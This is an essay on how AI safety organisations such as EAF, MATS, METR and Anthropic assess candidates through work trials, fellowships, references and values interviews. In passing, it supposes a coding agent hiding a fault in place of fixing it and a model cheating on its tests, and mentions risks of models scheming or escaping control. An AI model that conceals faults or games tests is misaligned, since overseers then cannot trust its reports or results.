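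EAF also graded one question at a time. Two people scored everybody's answers to one question before moving on to the next, and the order of candidates changed each time. A grader who reads a whole application at once may let a strong first answer raise the marks for the rest, as the recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study seem to have done. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, used the same method when it hired a research communicator in 2023. All of its reviewers thought the method improved their grading, according to its *Hiring retrospective*.

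It is harder to show that anonymity makes the outcome fairer. The proportion of women among EAF's candidates stayed fairly constant from stage to stage, but EAF had no comparison group. Julia Wise later told EAF about evidence that hiding names can lead to fewer women being hired. This could happen if graders who see names already favour women, since anonymity removes that preference as well as any prejudice. EAF took this evidence as some reason not to hide names in future.

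Candidates can also have an advantage that is visible in the work itself, such as writing better English or spending longer on the task. Giving What We Can told applicants that the first stage would take 20 to 60 minutes, but now thinks many spent much longer and probably did better as a result. For the next test it used software that recorded when each person started, and several still went over the limit. An anonymous grader also can't ask candidates to explain their work, which is a bigger drawback now that AI models can do much of it.

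### What a trial adds

In a work trial, a supervisor can criticise a candidate's draft and see how the next one changes, rather than rely on the candidate's description in an interview of how they respond to criticism. Suppose METR asked an engineer to find out why a test of an AI model gives different results each time. Over two days, its staff could see whether the engineer asked what the test was for, noticed that a coding agent had hidden the fault instead of fixing it, and told anyone when they got stuck. The candidate would also find out what METR is like to work for.

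Most people can stay on their best behaviour for two days, so METR's trial probably measures something between maximum and typical performance. A longer trial would get closer to typical performance and reduce the effect of luck. Suppose one day's observation has a reliability of 0.3. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reliability rises to 0.46 after two days, 0.68 after a working week and 0.90 after four weeks. The maximum possible validity therefore rises from 0.68 after two days to 0.83 after a week and 0.95 after four weeks. Another eight weeks would raise it only to 0.98.

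The real gains from a long trial are probably smaller, because the days aren't independent. A candidate who gets a badly chosen project or an impatient supervisor may have that problem for the whole month.

EAF and Giving What We Can came to different conclusions about how useful work trials are. EAF invited four finalists to work with it for a week, three of them in its Berlin office. Each worked with their potential supervisor on two research projects or five operations projects, and met with every member of staff. EAF found the week very useful and considered extending it to four weeks. Giving What We Can thought it had arguably learned more from its two-hour work test than from its 11-hour trial.

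The different formats may explain this. Giving What We Can's trial consisted of a three-hour test and an eight-hour test, each including a meeting with a colleague, so it was mostly a longer version of the test the candidates had already passed. The eight-hour test had to be done in one block, which the charity later considered a mistake because it was stressful and unlike the job. Only five of about 145 applicants reached this stage, and one withdrew because of how the trial worked. The charity's experience is a good argument against repeating a test at greater length, but it provides little evidence about spending a week with a team.

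Employers can find the money to pay candidates for work trials more easily than the time to supervise them. At $250,000 a year, the bottom of the range in METR's research advertisement, a candidate would earn about $1,900 for two days and about $19,000 for four weeks. If a senior researcher spent two hours a day with each of four candidates, a four-week trial would take 160 hours of the researcher's time, or about a month of full-time work.

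Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, tried extended trials on a larger scale. Muehlhauser recounts in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that the organisation hired five people from that year's recruitment of research analysts. The trials were harder than Open Philanthropy had hoped, and it decided not to run such a large programme the next year. EAF's smaller round, which had 66 applicants and led to two immediate offers, still took about 400 hours of staff time.

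None of these organisations has shown that its work tests or trials predict performance after hiring. EAF came closest to a statistical analysis, but it compared the stages of its hiring process with one another. First-stage scores had a correlation with work test scores of 0.57 for the operations job and −0.06 for the research job. There were apparently only seven operations candidates and nine research candidates. With nine people, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

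*Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* says that EAF can't tell how well any of its measures predicts actual work. EAF included a cognitive ability test largely because of an updated version of Schmidt and Hunter's estimates of how well such tests predict job performance. Sackett and colleagues have since argued that those estimates were too high.

### Fellowships as long auditions

A fellowship lets employers observe people for months before deciding whether to hire them. The best-known AI safety fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and various safety organisations. The winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, pays $6,400 a month, and covers housing, meals, travel and computing costs.

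Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got an extension, according to MATS's *Winter 2026* page. In August 2026, MATS also announced a residency of 6 to 24 months. A mentor could therefore see someone's work for well over a year before offering them a job.

Getting into MATS is now about as hard as getting a job. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or roughly 5%. These figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's own data, which MATS doesn't seem to have announced. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. For people applying to do experimental research, the formula was:

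score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS counted the research score in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring field and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. A physicist with no experience in AI might therefore need a research score two thirds higher than someone with directly relevant experience to get the same credit. About 600 people advanced to the last stage, where mentors chose among them.

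*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one successful application for autumn 2026. The applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on it, including about four on two tests and at least 20 on essays for nine groups of mentors. One test covered coding. The other covered "research taste" and asked candidates to suggest explanations for the results of a fictional AI scenario and decide which to investigate first. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores posted online. Eight of the nine groups turned the applicant down, but OpenAI's safety team said yes after a 25-minute interview.

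The applicant plausibly attributes some of this to luck, but the groups also look for different things, which a single ranking of applicants would hide. MATS found that mentors who study the internal workings of neural networks gave particular weight to mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its earlier figure, from when it had trained 446 fellows rather than more than 630, was about 80% for AI safety. These figures don't show how many would have found such jobs anyway, since the fellows were already strong applicants who wanted to work in the field. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that surveyed alumni most often credited the programme with giving them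 connections and a stronger résumé, rather than with teaching them skills. Only 123 alumni responded, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so.

MATS could fairly easily collect better evidence. It put about 63 applicants on a waiting list for summer 2026, and it could compare the careers of those who never got a place with the careers of fellows who only just got one, since the two groups were probably similar when they applied.

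### Longer auditions or more of them?

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. He concluded that the strongest hiring signal is direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. His interviewees considered this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They said they had too few senior people to train juniors, so they felt they couldn't risk a bad hire and looked for candidates who needed little supervision.

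The study summarises impressions and does not report how many interviewees held each view. MATS also benefits from the conclusion, because its programme provides the kind of observation that employers say they want, and the post ends with an appeal for donations. Still, the employers' preference is plausible, and they have no obvious reason to invent it.

The interviewees disagreed about how long to observe candidates. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials designed purely for hiring, which would produce less research but screen four to five times as many people.

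Short trials can lead to better hires than long ones because they let an organisation observe more people. An organisation might have time to observe either four people for a long period or 16 for a short one, and then hire whoever does best. If performance follows a normal distribution, the best of four people is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77. The short trial therefore leads to a better hire on average as long as its validity is more than 58% of the long trial's.

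This assumes that the 12 additional people are as good as the first four, and that a short trial can reveal the quality the employer cares about. If mentors closely supervise everybody for the first month, they will learn very little about who can work independently, however many people they observe. Short trials would probably work well for hiring someone to run experiments on an existing research plan, but an organisation has more reason to observe people for longer if the job is to decide what to research next.

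### Did the tests predict mentors' ratings?

MATS has something that the labs haven't published, which is a set of application scores alongside later ratings of the same people's work. Mentors rated each fellow on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The unsigned analysis compares the average of these ratings with scores on a timed CodeSignal test and with other information from the application. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*

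| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant had outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation of coding score with mentors' ratings | Share of the variation in ratings that application data accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 78% | 0.02 | 26% |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, test scores had almost no relation to what mentors thought of them. MATS calls this finding robust and treats it as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants.

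Range restriction makes the evidence weaker than it looks, because applicants with low coding scores got in only if something else about them was impressive. Let r be the correlation between coding scores and ratings among all applicants, and let a and b be the correlations of each with the overall basis for selection. Selection reduces the variance of that overall basis by a share k. If everything follows a normal distribution, the correlation among those admitted is:

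r' = (r − abk) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − b²k))

If a programme admits the top 12%, k is about 0.82. If a and b are both 0.5, a coding test with a correlation of 0.20 among all applicants would have a correlation of almost zero among those admitted, and a test with a correlation of 0.40 would have one of about 0.25. The average across the three cohorts, with nearly 200 fellows in total, was about −0.09, which is hard to reconcile with 0.25. The coding test was therefore probably a modest predictor at best.

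The true shares of variation explained in cohorts 8 and 9 are also likely to be well below the 34% and 26% in the last column of the table. With 55 to 67 fellows and perhaps seven to nine pieces of information about each, a statistical model would appear to explain 11% to 17% of the variation by chance alone. MATS suggests that applications are useful for spotting people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

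Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a group within MATS and give applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the fellowship's own application score and the test results of 87 people who finished. Range restriction was severe here too, since all 87 had passed several earlier stages. The labs seem to trust their test, since the six people who received offers averaged about 32 points, compared with 22 for those rejected afterwards, but this doesn't show whether the six did better research.

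Mentors' ratings of fellows are an imperfect measure of success, because they depend partly on how generous the mentor is and whether the project works out. Mentors rate four qualities, and the ratings tend to rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 60% to 70% of their variation. Either researchers who are good at one are usually good at the others, or mentors form one overall opinion and give similar marks for all four.

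### References and endorsements

Research on hiring gives some support to employers who trust colleagues' opinions more than ordinary references. In their 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of reference checks at 0.26, about half their figure for structured interviews, and the validity of ratings by a person's colleagues at 0.49. Both figures are old and, like others in that summary, may be too high.

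An ordinary referee usually wants the candidate to succeed and has no reason to be consistent from one letter to the next. One complaint in Teichman's study is that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A recommendation means more if the employer knows how the referee has described other people and how those people turned out. Teichman suggests that MATS mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. But if mentors' marks mostly reflect one overall opinion, as the existing ratings suggest, an employer may get the same judgment several times under different headings. Seeing all the marks a mentor has given would help more, because the employer could then give more weight to an eight from a strict mentor than to an eight from a generous one.

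EAF tried to get more than general praise from referees by asking them to rate the candidate's performance from 1 to 10 and say whether the candidate was in the top 5% of people they had worked with. It also asked what would worry them about hiring the candidate. EAF found the reference calls very helpful, although none changed a decision.

The evidence from MATS is weaker. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for other fellows. The difference is small, and the type of referee didn't improve predictions once the model included reviewers' scores. The analysis didn't cover what the referees said, so a detailed endorsement could still be useful.

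Endorsements also favour people who are already known. Someone in Nairobi who has done excellent work alone has no former colleague at METR to recommend them, and a hiring manager who relies on recommendations may never look at their work. The process reinforces itself, because people who get in through MATS become mentors and employers. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a former MATS fellow who now mentors on the programme. Apollo offers no internships, but its staff regularly mentor on fellowships, so taking part in one is probably among the best ways to get noticed.

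A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in *Hiring* (2023), suspects that many effective altruism organisations use assessments in ways that reject a harmful number of good candidates. The recruiter thinks this does more damage than it would at a bank, because these organisations also want people who know the movement and so have a much smaller pool to choose from.

### People who can't do a trial

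Very few employed people can take four weeks off for a trial, though most can take two days. One commenter on EAF's post calculated that its proposed eight-week application period and four-week trial would make the whole process last 17 weeks. Judging by EAF's own round, a candidate who reached the end would have about a 50% chance of a job, and anyone already employed would probably have to resign first. EAF had suggested letting candidates choose between one week and four, but the commenter pointed out that those who could manage only a week would have less time to prove themselves.

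Fellowships demand even more of candidates. MATS's stipend is equivalent to about $77,000 a year, plus housing and food. That is generous for a recent graduate but less than a third of the lowest salary in METR's research advertisement, and a parent may not be able to move to another city for three months at any salary. Fellowships are therefore a good way to assess people, but mainly those who are young or free to travel.

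Immigration rules exclude other candidates. A US work visa usually ties its holder to one employer, so a foreign engineer at Google may not be allowed to accept METR's pay for a trial. METR (2026) says it can probably sponsor a visa for someone it hires, but the paid trial comes before hiring. Offering these candidates an unpaid trial may also be illegal, and they would be working for free while their rivals got paid.

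Shorter tests that candidates can do at home exclude fewer people. Giving What We Can concluded that it should have considered letting candidates spread its eight-hour test over several days or weeks and record their own hours. This would rely on candidates' honesty, because those with more free time could secretly work longer, but carers could at least take part.

Employers can also make exceptions, although these may go to people who already have an advantage. EAF let one of its four finalists do the trial week remotely. It said it already had a good sense of how that person would fit into the team and would probably have refused otherwise.

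## Screening for mission and values

A work trial can show how someone handles a difficult project, but it reveals much less about why they want the job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo all try to find out whether candidates share their aims, and Anthropic holds a separate interview for this.

### What the employers ask

Apollo asks about a candidate's motives in the screening call, and its leaders assess mission alignment and cultural fit in an hour-long final interview, according to Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*. The organisation wants people with an "authentic motivation" to work on AI safety, including the risks that models scheme or escape human control. Because the final interview is the last step before an offer, the leaders can presumably turn down someone who did well at everything else, though Apollo doesn't publish how often they do.

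OpenAI lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things it looks for, next to collaboration, communication and openness to feedback. Its guide describes no separate round on mission and values beyond the first call, but the recommended reading includes the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles.

Anthropic first asks candidates to answer "Why Anthropic?" in writing. The Undercover Recruiter's *How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027* advises them to name something specific, since general enthusiasm about AI won't stand out among thousands of applications. Interviewers ask the question again in person. Exponent, which sells interview coaching, claims that every interviewer asks it, and one candidate on Glassdoor also had to give an opinion of the company's research papers.

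Anthropic's final round includes an hour-long culture interview, according to Fail Learn Repeat's *I failed my Anthropic interview*. The most detailed account is Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The interviewer can come from any department. The questions become more personal as the hour goes on, with repeated follow-ups about ethical dilemmas at work, and candidates do better if they show that they struggled with the choice.

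The interviewer also has a veto, so a low score rules out even a candidate who passed every technical round. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon before the share sale that the company rejects people who don't fit, however brilliant they are. He wants people with low egos who work well in teams and care about the public good.

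It's unclear how many candidates fail. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage get through "unscathed", according to The Information, but the rest could have received anything from a note of concern to a rejection. The same engineer said that Anthropic's recruiters often ask former colleagues and friends about a candidate's character.

### The question about worthless shares

In August 2026, Axios reported on one of the culture interview's questions (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). An anonymous applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered only a general question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them, which probably explains the difference.

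Two former employees told Mills that the question hadn't always been part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that some candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said the interview itself goes back to "day one".

One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy, because they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. They added that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Nobody has reported whether the answer led to a rejection.

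That was a good answer, because someone can support a decision to stop and still be miserable about losing most of their savings. Asking candidates how they would feel encourages them to claim feelings that hardly anybody would have, and those who won't pretend may look less committed than those who do. Anthropic would learn more of what it needs to know by asking whether they would back the decision and what they would do the next morning. Asking every candidate the same questions in the same words would also help, since research on structured interviews gives little reason to trust a round in which the questions vary.

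### Why motives might matter

The best reason to screen for motives is that much safety work depends on judgement that no one checks. For example, a researcher might have two days to find out whether a new model cheats on its tests. If twenty attempts to catch it find nothing, the researcher can write that up and go home, or stay and try a twenty-first, which might delay the release. No manager will see that a test was skipped, so the employer can't reward people for running it and has to hire someone who wants to know whether the model cheats.

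Security is another reason to screen for values. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls an FBI agent telling a staff meeting that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. A lab targeted in this way has good reason to care whether its engineers could be bribed. Dario Amodei also argues that trust makes a company easier to run. In Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*, he says he can be "entirely unfiltered" with employees if the company has hired people it trusts.

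High pay makes the problem worse, because it attracts people who would work on anything. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the November share sale. Early employees raise that average a lot, but a new engineer can see how much they gained.

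Amodei also asks new hires who chose Anthropic on principle to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided their choice, hoping those companies will copy it. This works only if the practice really was the reason.

These arguments are strong for someone who tests models or guards their weights, the files that contain a trained model. They are weaker for sales roles, which made up about 90 of the roughly 500 jobs Anthropic had open in August. Caring about a mission also doesn't give anyone good judgement. A devoted employee might accept a weak safety test because they are convinced the world is better off if their own lab stays ahead.

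### Rehearsed answers

Applicants to Anthropic know what its interviewers hope to hear. Some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, which is a sensible investment for someone who expects a much larger salary afterwards. The candidates most motivated by money therefore have the strongest reason to learn to hide that motive.

In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), Levashina and Campion found that over 90% of undergraduate job candidates faked to some degree in interviews. Between 28% and 75% did something closer to lying, depending on the kind of faking. In a study of real interviews, faking was related to getting a second interview or an offer.

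In an experiment in the same paper, candidates faked less when asked what they had done in the past than when asked what they would do in an imagined situation. So Anthropic's question about a moral quandary is probably better than its question about the stock. But the interview also relies on follow-up questions, and these increased faking, perhaps because people who have started a story feel obliged to finish it.

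Rehearsal could make the culture interview much less effective. Suppose 1,000 people reach the interview and 300 of them share the mission. If the interviewer passes 80% of those 300 and 30% of the rest, 240 committed people get through along with 210 others, which raises the committed share from 30% to 53%. If coaching doubles the pass rate of the uncommitted to 60%, 420 of them get through and the committed share rises to only 36%. In both cases, the interview rejects 60 committed people.

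Employers can get around this by asking candidates to give up money. When Vendrov joined in 2022, the recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had. He was unsure whether the offer depended on his answer, and said yes. A binding pledge would put off people who came for the money, but also people with debts or parents to support. A candidate also isn't very free to refuse a request from the person who controls the job offer. Anthropic now describes an optional scheme that matches employees' donations of up to 25% of their equity grant.

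### Familiar people and dissenters

Interviewers tend to like people who resemble them. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies. More than half of the evaluators ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in a job interview, and they often judged it by whether candidates shared their leisure interests, background and style of self-presentation.

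AI labs ask about ethics instead of sport, but shared background can influence those answers too. Huxiu reports that Anthropic candidates struggle to pass if they discuss only the surface risks of AI products, because the company wants to hear about the largest and most basic risks. People who have spent years among AI safety researchers know which risks those are and what to call them. An engineer who spent the same years preventing dosing errors in hospital software may care just as much but sound as if they had missed the point. Small organisations that already rely on colleagues' endorsements may favour the same people again in a values round.

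The effect on dissent is harder to judge. Anthropic seems to want some. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which draws on Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that the company expects candidates to think critically about it, and Huxiu reports that a well-argued challenge raises a candidate's score considerably. But candidates can rehearse a challenge too. It's also easier to welcome an objection to how Anthropic pursues its mission than an objection to the mission itself. One engineer may think that talk of human extinction is overblown, and another that nobody should be building these models. Either might be excellent at finding faults in a safety test, but it's hard to imagine both doing well in the culture interview.

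Anthropic's critics think its employees already agree too much. The Information reports that some researchers call them "cultish". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's description of a "constellation of beliefs" that Amodei has established through his essays, memos and talks.

Vendrov's account is more mixed. At lunch one day, somebody remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and an awkward pause followed. So the company did hire people with other motives, at least in 2022. Vendrov found the leadership very responsive to criticism, but he couldn't win any of the arguments and concluded that he needed to work harder. These are one junior employee's memories of about eight months when the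 company was tiny, but they suggest that employees can stop voicing doubts after they are hired, even if the interview doesn't screen out doubters.

Screening for values could also bring in more people who speak up, as long as the values are about the mission. Someone who cares whether AI goes well has a reason to object when the company cuts corners, but in an hour's conversation they can sound identical to someone who is loyal to the company and so has a reason to keep quiet.

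### What fit predicts

Psychologists call the match between someone's values and an employer's "person–organisation fit". *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) pooled the available studies and estimated that fit has a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.24 with lower turnover. The link with attitudes such as job satisfaction was stronger, at 0.31. An earlier meta-analysis, *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005), found only 0.07 for performance and 0.14 for lower turnover.

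Suppose an employer has plenty of candidates and rejects the half who fit less well. If fit correlates at 0.15 with performance, the remaining candidates would perform on average only 0.12 standard deviations better than the whole group. Screening for fit is more useful for retention. If 20% of hires would normally leave within two years, this screening would reduce that share to roughly 12% if fit correlates at 0.24 with staying.

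The turnover estimate of 0.24 comes from only eight studies, and research on fit often relies on questionnaires completed by people who already have the job and so have less reason to fake their answers than applicants do. An interviewer's impression after an hour is probably a worse measure, so the benefit of screening for fit at a lab could be smaller. It could also be larger for safety work, where a supervisor's rating would miss unseen work such as the twenty-first test. Arthur and colleagues argue that an employer who uses fit to decide whom to hire should hold it to the same standards as any other test. Anthropic has published nothing that would let outsiders check whether its screening meets those standards.

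Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026) reports that Amodei credits this kind of selection for Anthropic's retention, and that he says two people who left came back within two weeks and apologised. Huxiu puts Anthropic's two-year retention at 80%, the highest among its peers. SignalFire's 2025 report gives the same figure, compared with 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI.

Pay and growth could explain these numbers even if the culture interview had no effect. Few people leave while their shares are multiplying in value, whatever they think of the mission, and a fast-growing company can keep offering them bigger jobs. Anthropic also had only 300 people at the end of 2023, so a two-year retention figure published in 2025 can cover a few hundred at most. If it covered 150, chance alone could move it by about six points in either direction, which is more than the gap with DeepMind. The figure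 also covers almost none of the current staff. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five have been there for less than two years.

Huxiu also reports that engineers are eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. If this compares the number of moves each way, company size explains some of the difference, because OpenAI had about two and a half times as many people as Anthropic at the end of 2023 and so had more who could leave.

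The share sale may soon provide better evidence, because employees who stayed for the money will have much less reason to remain once they are free to sell. Even then, a departure won't prove that someone never cared about the mission, since a person with $40 million can also afford to do unpaid AI safety work elsewhere.
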